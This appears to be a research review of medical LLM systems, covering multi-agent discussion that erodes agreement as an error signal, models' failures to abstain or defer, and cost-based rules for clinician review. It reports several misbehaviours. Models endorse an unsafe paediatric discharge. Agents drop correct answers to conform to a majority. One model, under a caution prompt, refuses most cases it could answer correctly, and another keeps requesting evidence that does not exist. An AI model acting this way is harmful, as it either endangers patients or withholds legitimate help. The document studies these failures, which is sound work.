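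Nguyen and colleagues found that agents with wrong answers were only slightly more likely to change their minds during discussion than agents with right answers. When the first vote was split two to one, the lone dissenter adopted the majority's answer in 63–78% of cases if the dissenter was wrong and 59–72% if right. When only one of the three agents was right at first, the final answer was wrong 65–78% of the time.

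Qwen3-32B's results on MedQA show how discussion weakens agreement as a sign of correctness. The first vote was split two to one on about 220 questions. The majority was right on about 133 of them, the dissenter was right on about 61, and no agent was right on the other 26. After discussion, dissenters switched to the majority's answer 71.9% of the time when they were right and 76.4% when they were wrong. At those rates, about 44 right dissenters and 122 wrong ones would switch, making 166 of the split votes unanimous. About 102 of these unanimous answers, or 61%, would be right. The original majorities were right 60.5% of the time, so discussion would make the answers look much more certain without making them more reliable.

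The researchers used a simulation to check whether this behaviour was enough to explain the fall in AUROC. They kept the recorded votes on all other questions and regenerated the later votes on the two-to-one questions 200 times under different rules. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on MedQA:

| Votes used | Unanimous | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes before discussion | 81.2% | 0.69 |
| Actual votes after discussion | 96.8% | 0.54 |
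| Simulated: right and wrong dissenters switch at the same rate | 94.7% | 0.55 |
| Simulated: only wrong dissenters switch | 94.2% | 0.66 |

The two simulated rules made the votes unanimous to almost the same degree, but the AUROC fell sharply only when correct dissenters switched as well. The other five combinations of model and benchmark gave similar results. Agreement can therefore rise without destroying the signal, and the damage occurs when agents give up right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

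Discussion still lowered the AUROC on VM14K under each of two changes to the protocol. It fell from 0.63 to 0.55 when the researchers gave the agents each other's full analyses instead of a short report, and from 0.68 to 0.57 when they used all three models together. Before discussion, unanimous answers were right 86.3% of the time for this mixed panel and 79.8% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. After discussion, the figures were 73.5% and 72.7%. Most of the added agreement came from Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.1%, while the accuracy of the two larger models changed little.

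### Conformity in other experiments

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on 1,040 exam questions where the copies disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any others. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29% changed to another copy's answer when the copy saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

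Nguyen and colleagues did not include this control, so some of their dissenters might have switched without reading the report. When one of three copies of the same model dissents, its vote may be an unusual random draw, and a second draw would often match the majority. This would change the explanation for the switches, but agreement after discussion would still be a poor guide to errors.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason why discussion may not improve accuracy. In their model, an agent holds units of belief in each possible answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to its units. After reading the other agents' answers, the agent adds one unit to an answer for each vote it received.

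Suppose five agents each start with six units for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Each agent then adds one unit per vote to the answer that vote supports. On average, three of the five votes will be right, which leaves each agent's chance of being right at 9/15, still 60%. If four of the five votes happen to be wrong, each agent's chance drops to 7/15, or 47%. This makes the chance of being right a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. The votes can move the group towards either answer, but on average they don't make the right one more likely.

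Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly fit this theory. Across seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% accuracy with a simple majority vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. Debate did slightly better on the medical questions, at 81–82% compared with 79%, but five copies of Llama-3.1-8B did better on those questions with a simple vote.

How readily a model adopts other models' answers depends on the model and the task. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials on average, and in 6.7% when told to reason step by step. Both rates are far below those Nguyen and colleagues found in the medical study, possibly because they counted switches only on questions where the model's own copies had already disagreed. Since step-by-step reasoning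 lowered the rate, newer models that reason at length may also conform less, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test any and had switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode.

A model can also adopt the majority's answer while information that supports its original answer remains detectable inside it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested models on facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The models first answered correctly, then received the same wrong answer from three scripted peers. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer on 8% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%.

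The researchers then examined the models' internal activity for signs of the unstated step, such as Spain. In three of the four models, they could still detect it after the model had switched to the majority answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could barely detect it unless they hid the model's earlier answer. These results show that a vote count can miss information that conflicts with the majority, though they don't prove that a model "believes" its original answer.

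Published medical systems have similar problems. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an AI auditor to check 14,400 runs of six systems. The auditor flagged 98.4% of cases because agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence, 28.8% because the final answer gave too much weight to an agent's role, and 5.1% because a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view. Medical experts rejected 48 of 200 flagged examples, so these rates are approximate.

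### Keep the first votes, or discuss only disagreements

Operators can avoid most of the loss by recording the votes cast before discussion and using them to decide which cases need review. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that continues to discussion only when the first three votes differ. Its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the full protocol's in every setting, and it averaged 4.5–7.0 calls per question instead of nine. Ranking its answers by agreement among the first votes gave an AUROC of 0.62–0.70.

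The other remedy starts with five independent samples from one model. If at least four match, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, the question goes to discussion. On MedQA, this method sent 5–29% of questions to discussion and was 1.2–4.2 points more accurate than discussing every question. However, it was significantly more accurate than taking the most common of the five samples in only one of the six settings (Llama-3.1-8B on VM14K, by 2.0 points), so the main benefit came from avoiding unnecessary discussion.

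A system that already runs the full protocol can also flag any question on which an agent changed its vote. This signal had an AUROC of 0.64–0.67 on MedQA, close to that of the first votes.

### Sharing evidence instead of answers

The radiology study by Farajiamiri and colleagues had a different outcome when its 34 models received the same neutral reference report, which had a section for every answer option. No model saw another model's answer.

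Agreement and average accuracy both rose, as the previous section described. The share of models that chose the most popular answer remained strongly correlated with the share that were right, at 0.88 without the report and 0.87 with it. This correlation is partly built in, because the two shares are equal whenever the most popular answer is right.

A fairer test is whether the most popular answer had more support when it was right than when it was wrong. On the 104 questions from one of the study's two datasets, the published results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86 without the report and 0.89 with it. The other 65 questions are less reliable because some of the published majority shares are lower than five answer options allow. The popular answer was wrong on only 12 of the 104 questions without the report and 14 with it, so the small rise may be due to chance. But there was no sign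 of the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues found.

The report raised the models' average accuracy, but the number of questions on which the most popular answer was right fell from 153 to 149 out of 169. An operator who released only the most popular answer would have gained nothing from the report in this test.

Confident failures were rare. At least 80% of models agreed and fewer than 40% were right on one question without the report and three with it. In one of the three, a patient with bone cancer had a sudden drop in blood pressure after surgery, and a scan showed blockages in the arteries of the lungs. With the report, 82% of the models chose a blood clot, the more common cause, but the reference answer was fragments of tumour. The question did not include imaging details that would distinguish the two.

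### What may explain the difference

The most likely explanation is that the models shared different kinds of report. In the consultation protocol, the report came from the agents' own analyses and could reveal which answer most of them preferred. In the radiology study, it came from an outside source and contained no votes. Outside evidence can add new information that favours the right answer, which a count of the agents' own answers cannot do. This is an inference, because neither study compared the two kinds of report.

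With the radiology report, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 51% to 71% and Ministral-8B's rose from 54% to 76%, while the accuracy of many of the stronger models changed little. Some of the extra agreement therefore came from weak models using new information to reach the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B also improved when it consulted two larger models, but their votes already contained most of what it could learn from them.

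Panel size may matter too. Agreement among 34 models can take many values, so it can still rank cases after most models have moved towards the same answer. With three votes, every unanimous case has the same score. The radiology test by Wind and colleagues supports this explanation, since reference passages increased unanimous errors in their three-model panel even though the models never saw each other's votes.

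Some systems share both evidence and answers. In later rounds, the system in *Unanimously Wrong* shows the model its previous answers and the documents it has retrieved. The error rate on MedQA was 13.4% for answers that were unanimous in the first round and 58.2% when the process ended in the fourth. Harder questions take more rounds, which probably explains much of the difference. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which encourages agreement whether or not the evidence supports it. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give the same models the same questions with only evidence, only other models' votes, or both.

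## Can a model decide for itself when to ask or defer?

Current models can't reliably decide when to ask or defer. They often answer when they should ask a question or pass the case to a clinician, and prompts that make them more cautious can also make them refuse cases they would have got right. The review rules in earlier sections compare several of a model's answers, whereas *abstention*, in which the model itself declines to answer, needs only one run. A model that asked for a missing fact could also prevent an error that every run would otherwise repeat.

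### A missing fact, or a case for a clinician

Suppose a patient asks which painkiller to take for back pain and doesn't mention any other drugs. The model should ask what else they take, because the patient can reply in seconds and the answer may allow a safe recommendation. Now suppose the notes show that the patient takes warfarin, has had a stomach ulcer and is in severe pain. No obvious fact is missing, but every option carries a risk, so the model should defer to a clinician, who can weigh them.

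*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) points out that a single "abstain" option hides the difference between asking and deferring. An operator who sees "abstain" can't tell whether to send the patient a question or find a clinician.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) notes that a model can express low confidence in a diagnosis and still give it, because it is biased towards responding. Testing a model's stated confidence therefore doesn't show whether it will withhold an answer when it should.

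### Exam questions with a missing fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested abstention on about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions. They added an option to abstain, then used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the fact that mattered most for each answer. These are the abstention rates on MedQA when the models answered directly, without examples or written reasoning:

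| Model | Complete question | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| phi-4 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano never abstained either. When the key fact was missing, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 80% to 65%, but it still answered every question.

Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but not very selectively. On the incomplete questions, it was right 43% of the time when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it answered about half of them and was right on 49% of those. This 6-point gain is within the range that Eryılmaz and colleagues found when they withheld the half of answers with the most disagreement, although they used other models and questions.

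Human annotators checked 49 of the incomplete questions and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38. The Qwen models abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 where the annotators thought abstaining was unnecessary.

The prompts probably discouraged abstention, because they told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it. The right answer was also still on the list, so a guess could be correct. The 0% rates therefore don't show how these models, which are now old, would behave if an operator encouraged them to abstain.

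Token probabilities changed even when the model didn't abstain. For each question, Machcha and colleagues used them to build a set of answer options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, so a larger set means more uncertainty. GPT-4.1's average set grew from 2.0 to 2.9 options when the key fact was missing. This average doesn't show how well set size would identify individual errors.

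### Questions with no right answer

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain". They presented the choice as safety-critical, with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five models questions from MedQA and AfriMed-QA, half of which had no right option, and told them to abstain if no option was appropriate. They also tested free-text answers to 861 health questions from OpenAI's HealthBench and 191 adversarial requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have, first with a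 basic prompt and then with one that encouraged caution:

| Model | MedQA, no right option | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

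Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the adversarial requests, so a model's abstention rate on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another. The cautious prompt lowered most models' accuracy by only about 1 percentage point on questions that had a right answer. Grok 3, which improved most on MedQA, lost more accuracy.

On HealthBench, the models responded much more to signs of danger than to missing information. When a question lacked context, they answered inappropriately 5–36% of the time if it sounded urgent and 73–96% of the time if it sounded harmless. In one harmless-sounding case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with no other details, and Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave interim advice. LLM judges scored the free-text answers, so these rates are less certain than those for the exam questions.

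Models also sometimes complied with a dangerous request after recognising the danger. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge under both prompts, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 complied after mentioning the risk.

A more accurate model does not necessarily abstain more sensibly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and LLMs graded written answers and could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge. Physicians abstained more as the questions got harder. The two LLMs whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained, so reviewers could not have used abstention to choose which of their grades to check. More reasoning does not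 seem to help either. Machcha and colleagues found that switching on the Qwen models' thinking mode slightly reduced abstention.

### Decide, ask or defer

Yang and Wu tested whether models could choose between asking and deferring. They took 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions from a dataset called DDXPlus and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's evidence. This gave 200 cases, which they ran in steps:

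1. The model saw the available evidence and a list of possible diagnoses, but not how much evidence was hidden. It chose to diagnose the patient, ask for more information or defer to a clinician.
2. If it asked, it saw a list of questions about the hidden evidence and picked one.
3. The program retrieved the answer from the patient's record.
4. The model then had to diagnose or defer. It could not ask again.

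These were the first choices across the 200 cases:

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37 | 130 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 130 | 67 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 107 | 42 | 51 |

At least two models chose different actions in 137 cases. Most often, Qwen asked while the other two diagnosed. Even among the 50 cases with complete records, the models differed on 37. An operator who switched from Gemini to GPT would send 17 times as many of these cases straight to clinicians without changing any rule. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models at their defaults.

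Qwen requested more information in 25 of the 50 complete cases, although the record contained no more. Nothing available to the model indicated this. A real clinician can usually find something else to ask or test, but a system that keeps requesting information needs a rule for when to stop.

### Did the model ask useful questions?

To find out whether Qwen chose its questions well, Yang and Wu repeated each of the 105 cases where it had asked and hidden evidence remained. This time, the program revealed a random item from the same list:

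| Final outcome | Question Qwen chose | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
| Deferred | 34 | 45 |

Qwen made 11 more diagnoses after its own questions than after randomly drawn ones, of which 6 were right and 5 wrong. Its accuracy when it made a diagnosis was about the same, at 65% and 67%. The answers to its own questions seem to have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis but not more reliable, though even the increase in diagnoses was only borderline statistically significant. The random draw picked the same question as Qwen in 24 cases. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times, counting a deferral as worse than a right diagnosis but better than a wrong one.

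### Wrong decisions avoided, right decisions lost

Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 cases with only two options, to diagnose or abstain:

| Final outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra options reduced Qwen's coverage (the share of cases it answered) from 68.5% to 54%, but its selective risk (the error rate among those answers) rose from 23% to 28%.

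More answers changed than the totals suggest. With three options, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became right ones or deferrals, but 43 of the 105 right diagnoses became wrong ones or deferrals. Since the number of wrong diagnoses fell by only two, Qwen must have made at least 12 new errors in cases where it had previously been right or abstained. A right diagnosis that turns into a deferral takes a clinician's time and may delay care, while a new wrong diagnosis can harm the patient directly.

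The extra options helped most on complete records, where wrong diagnoses fell from 9 of 50 to 2. However, half of those cases ended with a request from Qwen for evidence that didn't exist. In practice, a clinician would have to take over those cases.

Yang and Wu could count right and wrong diagnoses, but DDXPlus doesn't specify when a model should ask or defer. People may also disagree about this. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a case in which a model chose the reference triage level, but a clinician thought it had committed too early because the diagnosis would take time to become clear. In another case, the clinician read a hedged answer as a deferral and thought the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation.

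### Prompts that make a model check its evidence

An *evidence-sufficiency prompt* tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, judge whether it has enough, and avoid a definite answer if it doesn't. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared such a prompt with a standard one on 300 items for each of four models. The main measure was how often a model gave a definite diagnosis or plan on inadequate evidence without admitting uncertainty or asking for what was missing. According to an LLM judge, this rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. The share of responses that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%, and potentially harmful treatment advice fell from 13.2% to 3.3%.

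The cost appeared in cases where the models already had all the information they needed. Correct diagnoses there fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and the loss differed greatly between models:

| Model | Unsafe definite answers | Change in correct diagnoses, complete cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | −10 points |
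| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | −58 points |

With the new prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash abstained on 82% of the complete cases, up from 18%. The four changes average about −19 points, but the overall figure is −30, so the models must have contributed unequal numbers of cases to it. The results for each model are a better guide for an operator choosing between them.

The measured safety gain depends on the judge: the reduction was 24.7 points with the first LLM judge but 13.1 with a second, Claude Sonnet 5. Physicians reviewed the cases that only the first judge had flagged and agreed with the second judge on all 46 they could assess. In a separate sample of 120 responses, the first judge rated 44% unsafe, while physicians rated 6.7% unsafe. The absolute rates in the table are therefore probably much too high.

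The models' behaviour does seem to have changed. When Afrasyab kept the prompt's headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the share of responses that the first judge rated unsafe rose to 79.8%, so the judge was not simply rating responses as safe because they had the headings.

### Deferring during a conversation

In an emergency call, a model may only need to wait, because people are already asking questions. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow a conversation between a patient and clinicians. At regular intervals, the model either defers or names a diagnosis, which it can change later.

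Training is difficult because a record gives the final diagnosis but not the moment when someone could first have known it. Ge and colleagues estimated that moment by drawing several diagnoses from a model at each point in a conversation and measuring the share that were right. They chose the earliest point from which that share stayed high, ignoring the opening exchanges, where a right answer might be a lucky guess. They treated deferring as correct before that point and diagnosing as correct after it. A second stage of training rewarded the model for diagnosing early, being right the first time and staying right.

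They tested it on 60 transcribed emergency simulations and 69 conversations from history-taking exams. Its first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of the emergency simulations and 51.2% of the exam conversations, the best results among methods that trained the same small model. After its first diagnosis, 16.4% of its outputs in the emergency simulations and 48.3% in the exam conversations were wrong or went back to deferring. Both rates were lower than those of every other method, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which received only instructions and had their thinking modes turned off.

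The first correct diagnosis came with an average of 66% of the conversation left in the emergency simulations and 38% in the exam conversations, counting conversations the model never diagnosed correctly as 0%. The model could therefore help a clinician who is already present by suggesting the diagnosis earlier. If nobody were there to check, its first diagnosis would be missing or wrong in almost a quarter of the emergency simulations and half of the exam conversations.

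### Can this replace a rule based on agreement?

None of these studies compares a model's own deferrals with an agreement rule on the same cases, so it is not known which would find more errors for the same amount of review. The closest comparison is from Ge and colleagues, whose trained model was right the first time more often than models that gave a diagnosis whenever their confidence passed 0.5. But that rule used confidence rather than agreement, and the models were also trained differently.

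For now, an external rule is the safer way to choose which outputs to review, partly because the operator can adjust it. For example, the system in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) recommends drugs but defers when a calculated confidence score is too low. Raising the threshold makes the released recommendations more accurate but leaves more cases for specialists. The operator has no such control over a model that never abstains, and a new prompt can change the model's behaviour unpredictably, as happened when Gemini lost 58 points.

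Whether a model abstains can also vary between runs. When Afrasyab ran two cheaper models five times on the same items, the judge gave all five responses the same safety label only 68% of the time. An operator who relied on a single run would release answers to some questions on which the model would have abstained in another run.

Asking can uncover a fact missing from the notes, such as the patient's warfarin use, which an agreement check can't do. An operator could therefore treat a request for information or a deferral as an extra reason to hold an answer back, while still applying the agreement rule to every answer the model gives. Doctronic's system, which has a duty to pass complex cases to a physician, would likewise be safer with an outside check in case it misses a complex case.

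## How many outputs should be reviewed, and which ones?

An operator should review an output when the harm the review is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. This depends on how often the reviewer and the model are each wrong, so the right percentage of outputs to review varies between systems. In the worked example below, reviewing the 19% of answers with split votes removes almost half of all errors if the reviewers are always right, but leaves the total unchanged if they are wrong as often as the model on those questions.

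### When a review is worth its cost

The decision for each case depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the model's answer is wrong.
- *q* is the probability that the answer is still wrong after review.
- *H* is the harm a wrong answer would do.
- *C* is the cost of the review, including the clinician's time and any delay for the patient.

If the answer goes out unreviewed, the expected harm is pH. If a clinician reviews it, the expected harm is qH, and the operator also pays C. Review is worthwhile when qH + C is less than pH, which is the same as:

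(p − q) × H > C

H and C need the same unit, such as minutes of clinicians' time. Suppose a review takes 5 minutes, and the operator would spend up to 60 minutes to prevent one wrong answer of this kind. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong and the reviewed answer has a 10% chance, the review is worth 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes. That is well over the 5 minutes it takes, so the operator should have the answer reviewed. If the model's chance of being wrong is only 15%, the review is worth 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, and the operator should release the answer without review.

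Dividing both sides by H shows that an output should be reviewed when p > q + C/H. In this example, the threshold is 0.10 + 5/60, or about 18%.

When the reviewer is wrong at least as often as the model, p − q is zero or negative, and review isn't justified however harmful an error would be. This assumes that their errors are equally harmful. If the model tends to miss emergencies and the clinician tends to order unnecessary tests, review can reduce harm without reducing the number of errors. The operator would then need a separate value of H for each type of error.

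### Where the rule comes from

The rule is a version of the *reject option* in pattern recognition, which lets a program decline to classify a case. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces the study of this option to Chow, who examined the trade-off between errors and rejections in papers from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection, so the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that chance must be above 80%.

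*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold on which the probability falls matters, not its exact value. An operator who knows which vote splits have an error rate above the threshold can therefore use vote shares without converting them into accurate probabilities.

Chow's rule covers the special case in which whoever takes over a rejected prediction is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes. Research on *learning to defer* drops that assumption. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if all errors are equally harmful and review carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The framework also allows the harm to vary between cases and adds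 a penalty for each review.

Mozannar and Sontag also note that the expert may have information the model lacks. A clinician who can examine the patient may have a much lower q than one who only rereads the notes, although the examination raises C.

To apply the rule fully, an operator needs estimates of both p and q for each kind of case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that automation depends on estimating algorithmic and human error case by case, and reports that better estimates improved results in medical applications. The operator therefore needs to record what reviewers decided and whether they were right, as well as the model's answers.

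### The review load for 1,000 exam questions

The votes that three copies of Qwen3-32B cast before discussion in the MedQA test by Nguyen and colleagues show how the calculation works. Suppose the system takes the most common answer, releases it if all three votes match, and sends it to a clinician otherwise. These are the results per 1,000 questions:

| Votes | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
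|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, released | 812 | 82 | 10% |
| Split, reviewed | 188 | 77 | 41% |
| All | 1,000 | 159 | 16% |

A clinician who reviewed 188 questions at random would see only about 30 of the 159 errors. If the clinician instead reviewed the 188 questions with split votes, they would see 77. The other 82 errors are in unanimous answers, which would go out unreviewed.

These results come from exam questions rather than patients, so a clinic can't use them to decide how many of its own cases to review. Each question has one right answer among four options, and its text contains the facts needed to choose it.

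How many errors remain also depends on the reviewers. The table assumes that they are equally likely to be wrong on every question they receive:

| Reviewer's error rate | Total errors, split votes reviewed | Errors avoided | Total errors, 188 random questions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 77 | 129 |
| 25% | 129 | 30 | 176 |
| 41% | 159 | 0 | 206 |

If reviewers get 25% of the 188 split votes wrong, they leave 47 wrong answers, down from the model's 77. At a 41% error rate, they also leave 77, so the reviews don't reduce the number of errors. Random review is worse than no review at both rates, because the model already answers most of the selected questions well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to random review, since clinicians would probably make fewer errors on an easier mix of questions.

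Under the rule, preventing one error takes about 2.4 reviews of split votes if reviewers are perfect, and about six if they are wrong 25% of the time. In the second case, the reviews are worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than six reviews.

Perfect reviewers would have to check about ten of the 812 unanimous answers to prevent one error, which could be justified if the errors were serious. But reviewers who were wrong 10% of the time would be about as accurate as the model on these answers. If they reviewed all 1,000 questions, about 100 answers would be wrong, compared with about 101 if they reviewed only the 188 split votes.

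### When there is time for fewer reviews

A clinic without time to review every split vote should start with the cases where a review prevents the most harm for the time it takes, but three votes give little information for ranking them. About 173 of the 188 split votes were two to one, and about 40% of those answers were wrong. The other 15 or so had no majority, and about nine of those answers were wrong. A clinician with time for 100 reviews could take these 15 first and choose the other 85 at random from the two-to-one splits. Those 100 cases would include about 43 errors.

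With a better signal, reviewers would find more errors in the same number of reviews. Nguyen and colleagues compared how well several signals identified wrong final answers from Qwen3-32B on MedQA. Agreement among five independent samples with written reasoning, drawn at a slightly higher temperature, had an AUROC of 0.77, versus 0.69 for the three specialists' first votes.

How the operator collects votes matters more than the number of votes. The useful signal that took the least compute was whether Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B gave the same letter without written reasoning. It needed only two calls and had an AUROC of 0.70. Asking Qwen3-32B for a letter three times with the same prompt reached only 0.54, close to guessing.

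### Why agreement is not enough when harms differ

Agreement can help estimate p, but it contains no information about H. Suppose a review costs 5 minutes, and the operator values harm in minutes of clinicians' time, as before:

| Case | Votes | p | q | H | Value of review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, diagnosed as muscle strain | Unanimous | 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 30 | Review |
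| Mild rash, choice of skin cream | Split | 40% | 20% | 10 | 2 | Release |

A rule based only on agreement would instead release the chest pain diagnosis without review and send the rash to a clinician.

Selective risk has a similar weakness because it counts all errors equally. For example, a system might receive 1,000 patient messages, 20 of which describe emergencies, and release 900 answers. If nine of those answers are wrong, selective risk is 1%. But if all nine errors are missed emergencies, the system has missed 45% of the emergencies.

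A study of hospital alarms shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a classifier, not an LLM, to use heart signals to keep an alarm, silence it or pass it on for review. The alarms warned of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 71% of them were false.

The researchers limited the share of silenced alarms that could be real. With a 5% limit, the system silenced 105 of 4,323 real alarms across repeated tests, or 2.4%. With a 10% limit, it silenced 690, or 16%, more than six times as many. Those 690 were only 6.8% of all the alarms it silenced, because it silenced more than 10,000 in total.

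An overall limit on errors can also hide a high error rate in one group of cases. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested whether compressed copies of 11 LLMs could replace the originals. The models had to accept or reject findings extracted from patient records, and the system passed a decision to the original model when the compressed copy was not confident enough. They set confidence thresholds intended to keep disagreement with the original below 5% overall. For OpenBioLLM-70B, however, the two versions disagreed on 17.4% of the findings that the compressed copy rejected.

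Separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections corrected this, but three of the models then had to pass every rejection to the original model. Two made too few rejections to test, and the third disagreed with its original too often. Lazem and Teahan measured agreement with the original model rather than correctness, but the same problem appeared with actual errors on the emergency questions in *Unanimously Wrong*.

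### A combined rule

A practical rule can use agreement alongside checks for problems that agreement misses. The system would apply these steps in order:

1. **Missing data.** If the record lacks a fact that the task requires, the system asks for it or sends the case to a clinician. For a prescription renewal, the required facts might include the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function.
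2. **High severity.** If the case could involve a condition on a list of dangerous ones, a clinician reviews it whatever the level of agreement.
3. **Low agreement.** If agreement is below the threshold for this type of case, a clinician reviews it.
4. **Random audit.** The system releases the remaining answers, but a clinician checks a random sample of them.

The second step could be triggered by a symptom, such as sudden chest pain, or by a dangerous disease named in any of the runs. It should not depend only on the model's final answer, because if that answer is muscle strain when the patient has a pulmonary embolism, searching it for dangerous diagnoses will find nothing. If four of five runs give muscle strain and one gives pulmonary embolism, that one run is enough reason for a review.

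The severity list should also contain only conditions for which review is likely to help. If clinicians are no better than the model at a particular decision, their review adds cost without making the answer more reliable. The operator may need a specialist or another test instead.

Each step adds to the workload. Suppose that of every 1,000 cases, 50 (5%) lack a required fact, 95 (10% of the rest) are on the severity list, 161 (18.8% of those left) have split votes, and clinicians audit 35 (5% of what remains). People would handle about 340 cases, compared with 188 if split votes were the only trigger.

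Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, tested a rule that combines several triggers. Their model sorted orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. It was a classifier built on a small language model, not a chatbot. The system deferred a case for any of three reasons:

- The model's confidence was below 0.60.
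- The symptoms in the note did not support the predicted category, according to a resource that physicians had reviewed.
- The text had a language problem, such as an unexpected mixture of scripts.

On 5,000 held-out notes, the model was right 71.5% of the time when the system accepted every answer. With the combined rule, the system accepted 72.3% of the answers, and 84.4% of those were right, so it released about 560 errors. It deferred about 1,385 notes, of which roughly 860 had wrong answers, so a reviewer would have found an error in about six of every ten.

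The result shows that a combined rule can concentrate errors among the deferred cases, but not how much each trigger contributed. The rule also had no severity list or random audit, and the researchers have not yet tested it with clinicians doing the reviews.

### Setting the threshold with local cases

An operator can't know the error rate at a given threshold without testing it on cases like those the system will receive. A simple approach is to try several thresholds on a sample and pick the loosest one whose observed error rate is below the limit. This is risky because the sample may be unusually easy by chance. *Unanimously Wrong* found that a threshold chosen without a formal test, with a target of 10%, let through errors at a rate of 15.7% on MedQA. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns against treating such a target as a guarantee.

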